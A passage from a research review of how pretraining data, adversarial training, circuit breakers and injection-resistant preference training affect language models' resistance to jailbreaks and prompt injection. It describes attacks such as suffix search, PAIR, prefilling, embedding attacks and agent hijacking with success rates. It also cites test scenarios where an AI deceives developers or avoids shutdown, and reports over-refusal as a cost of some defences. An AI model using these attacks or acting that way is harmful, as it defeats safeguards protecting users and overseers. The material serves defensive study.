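Rathi and Radford's work suggests that filtering makes refusal easier to learn when it leaves the filtered topic's vocabulary unfamiliar. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with token filtering refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. It only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones to do this. Toxic text mostly consists of familiar words in a harmful combination, so a model trained on little of it can't recognise it this way. Consistent with this explanation, the filtered models could recognise medical text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.

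How a developer removes the knowledge also matters. With document filtering, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So filtering out even specialised knowledge can make later safety training less effective.

Filtering can still reduce unwanted behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI systems from the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They then gave the model scenarios in which an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down, and had it choose between two actions. Filtering lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent. Keeping the discussion and adding synthetic stories about AI systems that behave well lowered it to 9 percent, though the stories made up only about 1 percent of the data.

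After the same post-training, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. A model pretrained on extra stories about badly behaved AI also chose it less often than the unfiltered model, which resembles what Li, Chen and colleagues found with toxic text. The test used multiple-choice questions with no attacker, so the results show a change in the models' tendencies but don't measure their adversarial robustness.

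Lu and colleagues found that some kinds of safety text protect a model's refusals better than others. They trained copies of a partly pretrained model on 500 million more tokens, using a different source for each copy, and then gave every copy the same post-training. During DPO, the refusal rate fell 32.2 points in the copy trained on general web text and 24.0 points in a copy trained on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. Text about values and how AI should behave, without worked examples, gave little or no protection. All of this text came at the end of pretraining, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) examines how much the timing matters.

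A model can also combine harmless facts into a harmful answer, which can make its knowledge hard to separate from its behaviour. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world to study this, with invented facts about which compounds cause which effects. Stating that a compound causes heart failure counts as a harmless warning, but naming a compound in reply to someone who wants to cause heart failure counts as harmful. They pretrained small models on text about this world, taught them to refuse harmful questions, and then attacked them by either writing the start of their answers or fine-tuning them on harmless data.

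Removing only the harmful statements left attack success rates of 30.6 percent for the first attack and 43.2 percent for the second, because the models could infer the removed content from the warnings. Rewriting the harmful statements left higher rates, at 43.0 and 62.0 percent. Removing both the harmful statements and the warnings brought both rates close to zero, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. This is a harder problem than O'Brien and colleagues faced, since their filter could remove a subject that few other questions depend on.

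Li, Tang and colleagues' own method removes the harmful statements and adds a label, "safe" or "unsafe", after every passage of the remaining text. Post-training uses the same labels, so the model labels its own answer as it writes and stops if it labels a passage unsafe. Attack success fell to 7.6 and 2.2 percent, with 75.0 percent accuracy on safe questions. The labels resemble Maini and colleagues' tags but also mark safe text and don't need a special decoding method.

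They repeated the experiment on real web text with models of 1.7 billion parameters and compared the results with SafeLM. All the models refused nearly every plain request. Their own models had the lowest attack success rates when an attacker wrote the start of the answer or added an optimised suffix. But SafeLM also had different pretraining data and post-training, so its higher rates can't be attributed to rewriting and tagging alone.

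## Experiments that change when safety data enters pretraining

SafeLM's training data included rewritten web text, refusals and harmfulness tags from the start of pretraining. Adding safety data later would be more convenient, because a developer could try several versions on a partly trained model without repeating the whole pretraining. But safety data added late may have only a shallow effect that later fine-tuning quickly removes.

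### Starting after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced SafeLM's interventions at the start, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or never. Until the interventions began, the models trained only on text rated as safe, so the model that never got them was trained entirely on filtered data, unlike an ordinary model.

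They tested each model after pretraining, after post-training that included examples of refusals, and after one more pass through the GSM8K mathematics problems. They also compared ordinary decoding, which picked each token at random from the ten most likely, with SafeBeam, which used the tags to discard risky candidate responses. The table shows which starting point for safety data gave the lowest attack success rate.

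| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, harmful texts to complete | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training, plain harmful requests | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K, plain harmful requests | About 20% | 0% |
| After post-training, optimised suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The differences were clearest after fine-tuning on GSM8K. According to the paper's text, starting safety data about 20 percent of the way through pretraining worked best for ordinary decoding at that stage. A figure caption gives the recommended start as 0 or 20 percent, so the gap between those two is probably small. Before post-training, the model trained only on safe data was the least safe under ordinary decoding, which fits Maini and colleagues' finding that filtering alone can backfire.

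Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general facts before it gets safety data. SafeBeam, by contrast, needs accurate predictions of the harmfulness tag, and a model that trains on tags from the start has longer to learn to predict them. In support of this, they found that a linear classifier separated safe from unsafe web text best when it used the activations of models that had tags from the start. However, these models were not the safest under ordinary decoding.

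The suffix attack is the hardest of these tests. Under ordinary decoding, when safety data entered pretraining made no noticeable difference to how well models resisted it. With SafeBeam, models that first saw safety data 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining resisted the attack significantly better than those that saw it from the start or never. The attack searched only for suffixes that would make the model begin its answer by agreeing, and apparently did not account for the tags. An adaptive attack could also search for suffixes that keep the tag's probability low, so these results may overstate how much protection SafeBeam gives.

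Introducing safety data early did not harm general abilities. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2 percent with an immediate start and 36.1 percent with safe data only. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the scores were 12.7 and 6.0 percent, perhaps because the rewritten texts keep facts that a filter removes. Under ordinary decoding, models with an early start complied with slightly more harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more of these requests, but a larger share of their answers was helpful.

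The start time also determines how much safety data a model gets. The interventions cover all 600 billion tokens with an immediate start, but only the last 240 billion with a start at 60 percent. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this problem but respond that the main effects are not monotonic, meaning that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models. That rules out more always being better, but an intermediate amount could still be best, which would produce the same pattern. SafeBeam's results on plain requests do fit the explanation that more safety data helps, since the model with the most tagged data did best.

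The results could also be due to chance, because Sam and colleagues appear to have pretrained only one model for each start time and set of interventions. The variation they report is between repeated samples of text. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that earlier safety studies never repeated a whole pretraining run.

### The same safety text, spread out or saved for the end

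Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, kept the amount of safety text fixed. They wrote a "constitution" of 35 principles and had a language model write first-person comments on web documents in light of it. The comments averaged 53 tokens and covered about 10 percent of the documents, including every document a classifier rated harmful.

They then pretrained five models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for one model, only in a final stage for another, and in both for a third. The other two had no comments, and the team also excluded harmful text from the training data for one of them. All five then had the same post-training.

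On eight collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks, every model trained with comments had a lower average attack success rate than the two models trained without them. Adding the comments only at the end of pretraining worked at least as well as spreading them throughout, both at this size and at 1.7 billion parameters. The comments helped most against the stronger attacks, except for PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. PAIR succeeded on 45 percent of requests, averaged over the five models.

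Spreading the comments out did help on moral dilemmas that involve an AI system. The model with comments throughout chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the model with them only at the end. The gap was about four points for the smaller models. These dilemmas involve no attacker, so a developer may need to time the comments differently to improve a model's choices than to make it resist jailbreaks.

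The comparison is somewhat uneven because the final stage with comments took about 73,000 training steps, while the ordinary final stage it replaced took 25,000. In those 73,000 steps, the model was trained only to predict comments. Minder and colleagues attribute the extra steps to inefficient packing of the documents. Still, the model with late comments received many more weight updates on safety text just before post-training, which could explain some of its resistance to jailbreaks.

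None of the timings made that resistance last through further fine-tuning. After the team trained the models on 60,000 chemistry examples, attack success on plain harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Including comments from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from post-training brought the rate back to about 2 percent for every model.

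### The last 500 million tokens

The experiment by Lu and colleagues covered a much shorter stretch of training. Their copies started from a checkpoint (a saved version of an unfinished model) of OLMo-2-1B, taken after 49 billion tokens. Each copy was then trained on 500 million more tokens from one of six sources: general web text, web text with a different filter, text about values, safety text, mathematical web text, or synthetic educational text. All copies then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, including refusals, followed by DPO on 60,000 preference pairs.

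After supervised fine-tuning, the copies were very similar in refusals, instruction following and general ability. The web copy refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2 percent. DPO then reduced these rates to about 57 and 64 percent. The table shows how far refusal rates fell during DPO, in percentage points, and includes a copy that skipped the extra 500 million tokens.

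| Test | No extra text | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

A developer who tested the models only after supervised fine-tuning would have had no reason to prefer the safety copy. About two thirds of the safety copy's advantage over the web copy comes from XSTest, which has only 200 unsafe prompts. These figures exclude prompts that overlapped with the safety text, including about a fifth of BeaverTails.

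The content of the extra text mattered, though perhaps not in the way its labels suggest. The text about values contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but protected little, so the copy trained on safety text was probably not just repeating refusal phrases. The synthetic educational text protected well on XSTest and poorly on AdvBench. After DPO, the overall refusal rates of the copies trained on educational text and safety text were not statistically distinguishable, which makes it harder to argue that only text about safety can have this effect.

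To test whether order matters, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, in opposite orders. During DPO, refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the copy that saw the safety text last and 35.9 points in the copy that saw it first. Because both copies saw the same data, the difference must come from the order or from chance. They repeated post-training three times for each copy, but this does not show how much the results would vary if they also repeated the extra pretraining.

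These findings are compatible with those of Sam and colleagues. In the timing study, every model that got safety data kept getting it until the end of pretraining, so the study did not test what happens when safety data comes early and then stops.

The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues rewarded the web and safety copies for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task about equally well, with 59.4 and 58.7 percent accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy. On a second arithmetic task, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. Neither task involved safety, so the lost refusals were a side effect of training.

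The result held in a second model family. In Pythia-1B, at a similar point in pretraining, DPO lowered the refusal rate by 25.3 points in the web copy and 10.5 points in the safety copy. The safety copy's refusal rate was about five points lower than the web copy's before DPO and about ten points higher after.

The protection faded when the same 500 million tokens came later in a longer pretraining:

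| Tokens before the extra text | Extra text as a share of these | Refusal protected, compared with web text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |

The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so it may not differ from zero. Lu and colleagues explain the decline by the shrinking share of safety text. To support this, they show that at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 50 million tokens of extra text still had a clear effect, while 5 million had almost none. If the effect depends on the share, a model that has already trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to match the original 1 percent. They did not test this, and a model may also become harder to influence as training goes on.

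This study measured refusals of plain harmful requests, which are related to robustness under attack but can change even when robustness does not. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, changing when safety data entered pretraining affected compliance with plain requests under ordinary decoding but had no noticeable effect on resistance to adversarial suffixes.

The refusals that the safety copy kept were also not very selective. In one check, it retained 13.2 more points of refusal than the web copy on XSTest's unsafe requests, but also 13.5 more on OR-Bench's harmless ones. Classifier scores for the harmfulness of responses showed at most a weak difference between the two copies. The safety copy's average accuracy on four general benchmarks was 0.9 points lower. On Pythia, however, over-refusal was the same for both copies.

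### Knowledge, values and later fine-tuning

Starting early is clearly better for removing knowledge. Rathi and Radford varied when they began filtering medical text, using models with up to 521 million parameters. Filtering only near the end was exponentially worse than filtering throughout, by their measure of equivalent compute. This is expected, because a model that has already learned medicine does not forget it just because the medical text stops.

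The evidence on values is more mixed. Tice and colleagues added their stories about well-behaved AI systems only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time. A model trained with stories throughout did little better, at 13.2 percent, despite having about ten times as many story tokens. Minder and colleagues found late training much less effective on their moral dilemmas. The results may differ because Tice and colleagues wrote stories to match about two thirds of their test questions, while the dilemmas tested values in situations that the comments did not target.

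Putting safety data into pretraining may also make its effects last longer than adding it only in post-training. Li, Tang and colleagues compared a model that learned their safety labels in both stages with one that learned them only in post-training. The labelling behaviour survived benign fine-tuning in both models, but under deliberately harmful fine-tuning it disappeared much faster in the model that had learned it only in post-training. The other model had also trained on far more labelled text, so timing may not be the only reason. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) controlled for the amount of data and found that moving some post-training data into pretraining helped small models retain capabilities through later fine-tuning. However, they measured loss on music text and did not test attacks.

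*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that adding alignment data between pretraining and post-training helped under favourable conditions, but that later training on small amounts of conflicting data could override what the model had learned. Most of the experiments used a single, fairly simple task.

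## Experiments with fine-tuning meant to make language models more robust

Most developers rely on post-training to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests, but the stages of post-training can work against each other. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four saved versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, from the pretrained model to the final one, against three kinds of jailbreak: a suffix found by gradient search, a prompt repeatedly rewritten by PAIR, and a template picked at random from eight ready-made ones. The attacker had up to ten queries for each of 200 harmful requests.

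| Version of Tülu 3 | Suffix search | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The pretrained model never learned to refuse, so its 100 percent attack success rate is expected. Supervised fine-tuning, which included safety examples, provided all of the protection, and DPO then removed much of it. Reinforcement learning made a clear difference only for templates.

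Over the last two stages, Tülu 3's own safety average fell by less than eight points, while the template attack's success rate rose from about 50 percent to about 90 percent. Even the 31 percent for the suffix search is probably too low, because the search ran for only ten steps and other evaluations commonly run 500.

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO overfits to preference pairs that cover few attacks, and that rewarding a model for correct answers does little to preserve its refusals. They didn't test either explanation. Repeating DPO with more jailbreaks among the preference pairs would be a simple test of the first.

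Reinforcement learning aimed directly at safety has mixed effects too. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, with SafeRL, a version that had this extra training. PAIR's success rate fell from 98 to 75 percent, and the template attack's hardly changed, going from 86 to 83 percent. But the suffix search's success rate rose from 36 to 67 percent, and on JailbreakBench from 28 to 63 percent.

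According to the paper's summary, this training increases the overall compute an attack needs. That holds for PAIR and the templates, but the suffix search needed less compute to reach 50 percent success after the training. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that SafeRL's training used attacks written in natural language, which optimised suffixes do not resemble. This would explain why the training did not help against suffixes, but not why the model became easier to attack with them than before.

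### Training on attacked prompts, embeddings and activations

PGD, the usual attack in adversarial training for images, changes the input in small steps, but words are discrete and can't be changed gradually. Researchers have therefore tried attacking language models at three points: the prompt, the embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens before the first layer), and the activations deeper in the network.

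Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, write the usual loss in a form that covers most of these methods. For a harmful request x, a harmful response y⁻ and a refusal y⁺, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=\log P_\theta(y^-\mid\hat x)-\log P_\theta(y^+\mid\hat x)-\log P_\theta(y_u\mid x_u),\qquad \hat x=\arg\max_{x'\in\mathcal N(x)}\log P_\theta(y^-\mid x')$$

The attack looks for the version of the request that makes the harmful response likeliest. Training then makes that response less likely and the refusal more likely. The last term uses ordinary conversations (x_u, y_u) to keep the model useful. The methods differ mainly in the set N(x) of changes that the attack may make:

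| Method | Changes allowed during training |
|---|---|
| R2D2 | Any suffix of a fixed length after the request |
| Continuous adversarial training (CAT) | Embeddings E(x) + δ, with the size of δ at most ε |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | Activations h(x) + δ in one or more hidden layers, with δ limited in the same way |
| MixAT | Embeddings E(x′) + δ, where x′ is a persuasive paraphrase of the request |

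Embeddings and activations are continuous, so projected gradient descent (PGD) can be used to find adversarial perturbations to them. This takes far less compute than searching for strong jailbreak prompts at every training step, which *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes as the main attraction. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) treat embeddings as the first of a network's internal states, so perturbing later ones is a natural extension. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Dékány and colleagues estimate a training cost of $192 for R2D2, $20 for CAT, $11 for MixAT and $8 for LAT. However, most perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any text, so the model trains mostly on inputs that users could not enter.

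Dékány and colleagues compared the methods on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that complies with 85 percent of harmful requests even without an attack. They used 40 requests from HarmBench, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. "Any of seven" is the share of requests for which at least one of six attacks or the plain request succeeded. The last column shows the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

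| Training | Suffix search | PAIR | Paraphrases | Any of seven | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 65% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5% | 42.5% | 40% | 70% | 50.8% |
| LAT | 45% | 85% | 62.5% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Paraphrases only | 55% | 15% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some suffixes | 2.5% | 5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

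Each method works well against attacks like those used in training. R2D2 stops every suffix attack but few paraphrase attacks, while training on paraphrases alone does the reverse. An attacker who can try several methods succeeds against each defence about three times in four. MixAT combines two kinds of attack in training and is much more robust, though its training and testing both included paraphrases.

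The LAT row probably understates how well the method works. Dékány and colleagues had to train that model themselves and found the settings hard to tune. On Llama-3-8B, at least one attack succeeded for 67.5 percent of requests against their LAT model, compared with 40 percent against the one LAT's developers released.

Small differences in how researchers run an attack can matter even more. When Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) earlier tested R2D2 on HarmBench with the same family of attacks, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, PAIR succeeded on 59.9 percent of requests, compared with 7.5 percent in the table above. The gap between the two results for R2D2 is larger than most of the gaps between defences.

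MixAT's advantage depends on updating the attacks as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all the training attacks in advance, using the original model, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25 to 52.5 percent on Llama-3-8B. Applying the embedding attack on top of a paraphrase also worked better than alternating between the two, but the difference was only three requests out of 40 on Zephyr and five on Llama-3.

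A more recent set of tests comes from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. They retrained CAT and a related method called CAPO, and then changed how training combines the losses of different examples. CAPO uses preference pairs. With f₀ for the original model, it computes

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y^+\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(y^-\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y^-\mid x)}$$

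and trains the model to bring h close to a fixed target, 1/(2β). This rewards the model for preferring the refusal under attack. Because the target is finite and the original model is the reference, CAPO needs no separate set of ordinary conversations.

Their own method, WARDEN, replaces the average loss with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\lambda\epsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\mathcal L/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right]$$

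so that the examples the model handles worst count for more. Here ε limits how far the weighting may move from a plain average, and κ keeps the calculation stable. Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3. If λ + κ is 10, the second gets about 55 percent of the weight. If it is 1, the second gets 88 percent.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues averaged attack success rates over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, the automated jailbreak method AutoDAN, and suffix search. On Mistral-7B, an open model with little resistance to attacks, WARDEN lowered CAPO's average from 44.1 to 20.6 percent and CAT's from 10.0 to about 5.7 percent. On Zephyr, it lowered MixAT's average from 1.25 percent to zero. These figures look far better than those in *MixAT*, mainly because the tests leave out PAIR and paraphrases, which CAT resists poorly. The released CAT version of Zephyr averages 5 percent here,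 but 70 percent of requests got past it in at least one of Dékány and colleagues' seven tests.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues took a different approach. Rather than train on attacks, they tried to disrupt the activations that a model needs to write a harmful answer, however the attacker obtained it. Their method, circuit breaking, uses two sets of text. One contains harmful responses, and the other contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse, examples of refusals. At step t of T, the loss is

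$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\max\big(0,\cos(r_0(x_s),r(x_s))\big)+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\|r_0(x_r)-r(x_r)\|_2$$

where r₀ and r are the activations of the original and the new model, x_s is harmful text and x_r is text to preserve. The first term turns the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones, which should leave the model unable to continue. The second keeps all other activations where they were, and its weight grows during training.

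Llama-3-8B was hard to train with circuit breakers because it normally refuses harmful requests, so it never reaches the harmful activations. Zou and colleagues solved this by removing the requests from much of the harmful training data and keeping only the responses. The trained model can then still refuse at the start, and the circuit breaker acts when a refusal fails.

In the original tests, circuit breaking lowered average attack success from 38.1 to 3.8 percent on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7 to 9.8 percent on Mistral-7B. The averages cover plain requests and nine attacks that were not used in training. With R2D2, the average was 31.7 percent on the same tests. One of the largest improvements on Llama-3 was against prefilling, where the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Prefilling's success rate fell from 84.9 to 3.3 percent, as one would expect from a method that acts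 during the answer. Circuit breaking also reduced compliance by 84 percent when Zou and colleagues attacked a version of LLaVA with altered images.

A model trained on harmful text from a single category resisted requests in that category best. Its protection carried over to other categories less well when the training category was narrow, such as cybercrime, than when it was broad.

One of the nine attacks optimised the embeddings directly and originally succeeded 9.6 percent of the time on Llama-3 and 15.7 percent on Mistral. Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported a 100 percent success rate on both models with a better-tuned version of that attack. The attack requires access to the weights, so the result matters most for models that anyone can download.

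### Preference training against injected instructions

Jailbreak defences have to recognise harmful requests, but the instruction planted in a prompt injection may be harmless in itself. The problem is only that the user did not write it. SecAlign trains a model to treat instructions differently depending on where they came from. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), some of whom also developed SecAlign, describe its latest version, Meta-SecAlign, and test it again in *SecPO*.

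The model receives untrusted text in a separate type of message. To build a training example, the developer takes a user instruction with accompanying data and inserts an unrelated instruction into the data. The chosen response y_c answers the user, and the rejected response y_r follows the inserted instruction. The undefended model generates both responses, so no human labels are needed. DPO trains the model to prefer y_c over y_r.

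The Meta-SecAlign paper reported single-digit success rates for attacks that used fixed injection templates. Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, where the attack success rate fell from 98.1 to 1.8 percent. Attacks that kept revising the injection in response to the model's behaviour still succeeded 85 to 95 percent of the time.

They blame this on two features of the training. The training injections are weak, and DPO's reference is the undefended model's response to the injected input, which is the very behaviour that the developer wants to remove. Their loss, SecPO, computes the reference on the clean input instead:

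$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right)$$

In DPO, x_inj would appear in all four places. Suppose the undefended model's log-probability for the rejected response is 10 higher than for the chosen one with the injection present, and 20 lower without it. Suppose also that training has reached the point where the two responses are equally likely. With β at 0.1, DPO's loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.31, because the model is already much better than its reference. SecPO's loss is still 2.13 and its gradient is about three times as large, so training keeps pushing the model away from the injected instruction. CAPO handles jailbreaks similarly, since its reference probabilities also come from the unattacked request.

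Chen and colleagues also added adversarial training. For each example, a version of PAIR tried 240 injections against the current model and kept the best. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for the 8-billion-parameter model. For Qwen3.6-27B, they reused the injections found for the smaller model. The table gives success rates for three attacks not used in training. The first two had up to 800 tries per example, and the third, a language model trained to write injections, had ten.

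| Model and training | Genetic search | Tree search | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| with adversarial training | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| with adversarial training and SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| with stored injections | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| with stored injections and SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

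Both changes help, but the comparison leaves out SecPO without adversarial training, so it doesn't measure the effect of the new loss alone. With DPO, training on stored injections gave less protection against the two searches than training on fresh ones, much as MixAT was less robust when its attacks were prepared in advance. With SecPO, the two models did about equally well, but they differ in size and family, so this is only weak evidence that a better loss can make up for using stored injections.

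The training data consisted of single instructions, but the protection extended to agents that use tools. On 80 tests from the AgentDojo benchmark, with 800 tries each, the genetic search hijacked the undefended Qwen model in 81.3 percent of them, Meta-SecAlign in 78.8 percent and the SecPO model in 8.8 percent. The protection also extended to instructions written on images, where the attack success rate fell to zero from between 80 and 100 percent, depending on the attacker's goal.

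The injections that still worked often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on another agent benchmark, the model also finished the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong. The defence also depends on the surrounding system labelling untrusted text correctly. Chen and colleagues tested the SecPO models only with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

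### Model size

A larger model might be expected to see through attacks better. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, all with the same kind of post-training:

| Parameters | Suffix search | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |

Larger models resisted the suffix search better, but size made almost no difference against the other attacks. The gain against suffixes may partly reflect the limit of ten steps. Reaching 50 percent success took twenty times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, but a determined attacker can use that much.

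In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider range of model sizes. They turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters into classifiers for six tasks, such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review is positive. They did the same with Qwen2.5 models on four of the tasks. Classifiers make models of different sizes easier to compare, because even the smallest do well on most of these tasks and it is clear whether an attack has worked.

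Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, a suffix search fooled the smallest Pythia almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task comparing the lengths of two words, size had no effect. For the ordinary chat versions of Qwen2.5, however, harmful requests with suffixes worked less often on each larger model. Howe and colleagues think this is because those models had safety training, and larger models learn more from it.

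Their adversarial training results support that explanation. In each round, they attacked the current model to get 200 new adversarial examples, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from over 90 percent to under 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more compute because each example takes more computation in a larger network.

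Larger models also stayed more robust when the attack changed slightly. After training on suffixes, they kept most of their robustness when the attacker's tokens appeared 90 percent of the way through the prompt, while small models improved slowly or not at all. When the tokens came at the very start, robustness did not carry over reliably at any model size.

Howe and colleagues then asked which side gains more from extra compute. For each Pythia model on the spam task, they plotted the attack compute A needed for a 2 percent success rate against the compute D spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the curves are roughly straight, which means that

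$$A\propto D^{s}$$

The slope s was below 1 for every size studied, so doubling compute on both sides favors the attacker. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled D would force the attacker to use only 41 percent more compute.

Larger models start from a better position because their curves lie higher. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. This is a long extrapolation from one task and one family of models. It also assumes that defenders train on suffixes. Howe and colleagues note that attacking embeddings or activations during training could take less compute and change how attack and defense compare.

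### Over-refusal and lost ability

Multiple-choice tests rarely show how much these defences reduce a model's usefulness. After fine-tuning with MixAT, Llama-3-8B scored 80.4 percent on a set of school science questions, slightly more than before. But its score for open-ended conversation on MT-Bench fell from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100, and the share of XSTest's harmless requests that it answered fell from 98 to 40 percent. On Qwen2.5-32B, at least one attack succeeded for 100 percent of harmful requests before MixAT and 7.5 percent after, but the model then answered fewer than half of the harmless ones.

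CAT produced a worse trade-off between robustness and helpfulness on Llama-3-8B. After training, the model answered only 48.4 percent of the harmless requests, and at least one attack still worked on 82.5 percent of the harmful ones, down from 90 percent before training.

WARDEN's best results can come with a similar drawback. It lowered CAT's average attack success on Llama-3-8B from 6.25 percent to zero, but the score on 40 simple harmless questions also fell, from 100 to 65 percent. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues call this the main exception, but the drop was larger on Zephyr, where one version of WARDEN nearly halved CAPO's attack success and the harmless score fell from 97.5 to 47.5 percent. Some of the robustness measured in these cases may be a general reluctance to answer.

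Circuit breaking did much less damage. MT-Bench scores barely changed for either model, whereas R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 7.6 for an ordinary Mistral. But refusals of real user prompts from the WildChat collection rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent on Llama-3 and from 2.0 to 3.4 percent on Mistral.

SecPO barely lowered the models' performance on ordinary tasks in Chen and colleagues' tests. Average scores on six general benchmarks stayed within a point of the undefended models' scores, and the Qwen model completed 71.7 percent of tasks on an agent benchmark both before and after training. Preserving performance may be easier with an injection defence, because the model can learn to ignore instructions in a marked block of text without deciding whether anything is harmful. Still, Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5.0, which has its own protection against injections,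 completed 70.0 percent of the same agent tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3 percent. They attribute much of Opus's lower score to excessive refusals.

Developers who use LoRA can adjust the trade-off between robustness and ability after training. Dékány and colleagues multiplied the LoRA weights by factors between 0 and 1.5 and found that attack success fell steadily as the factor rose. Above 1, the models began to refuse too much. For MixAT on Zephyr, factors between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of ability.

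## Experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning weakens language models

A business that adopts an assistant often trains it further on its own data, such as product manuals or customer emails. Even benign fine-tuning like this can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Maini and colleagues found this when they trained their models on school mathematics, though some kinds of pretraining reduce this effect.

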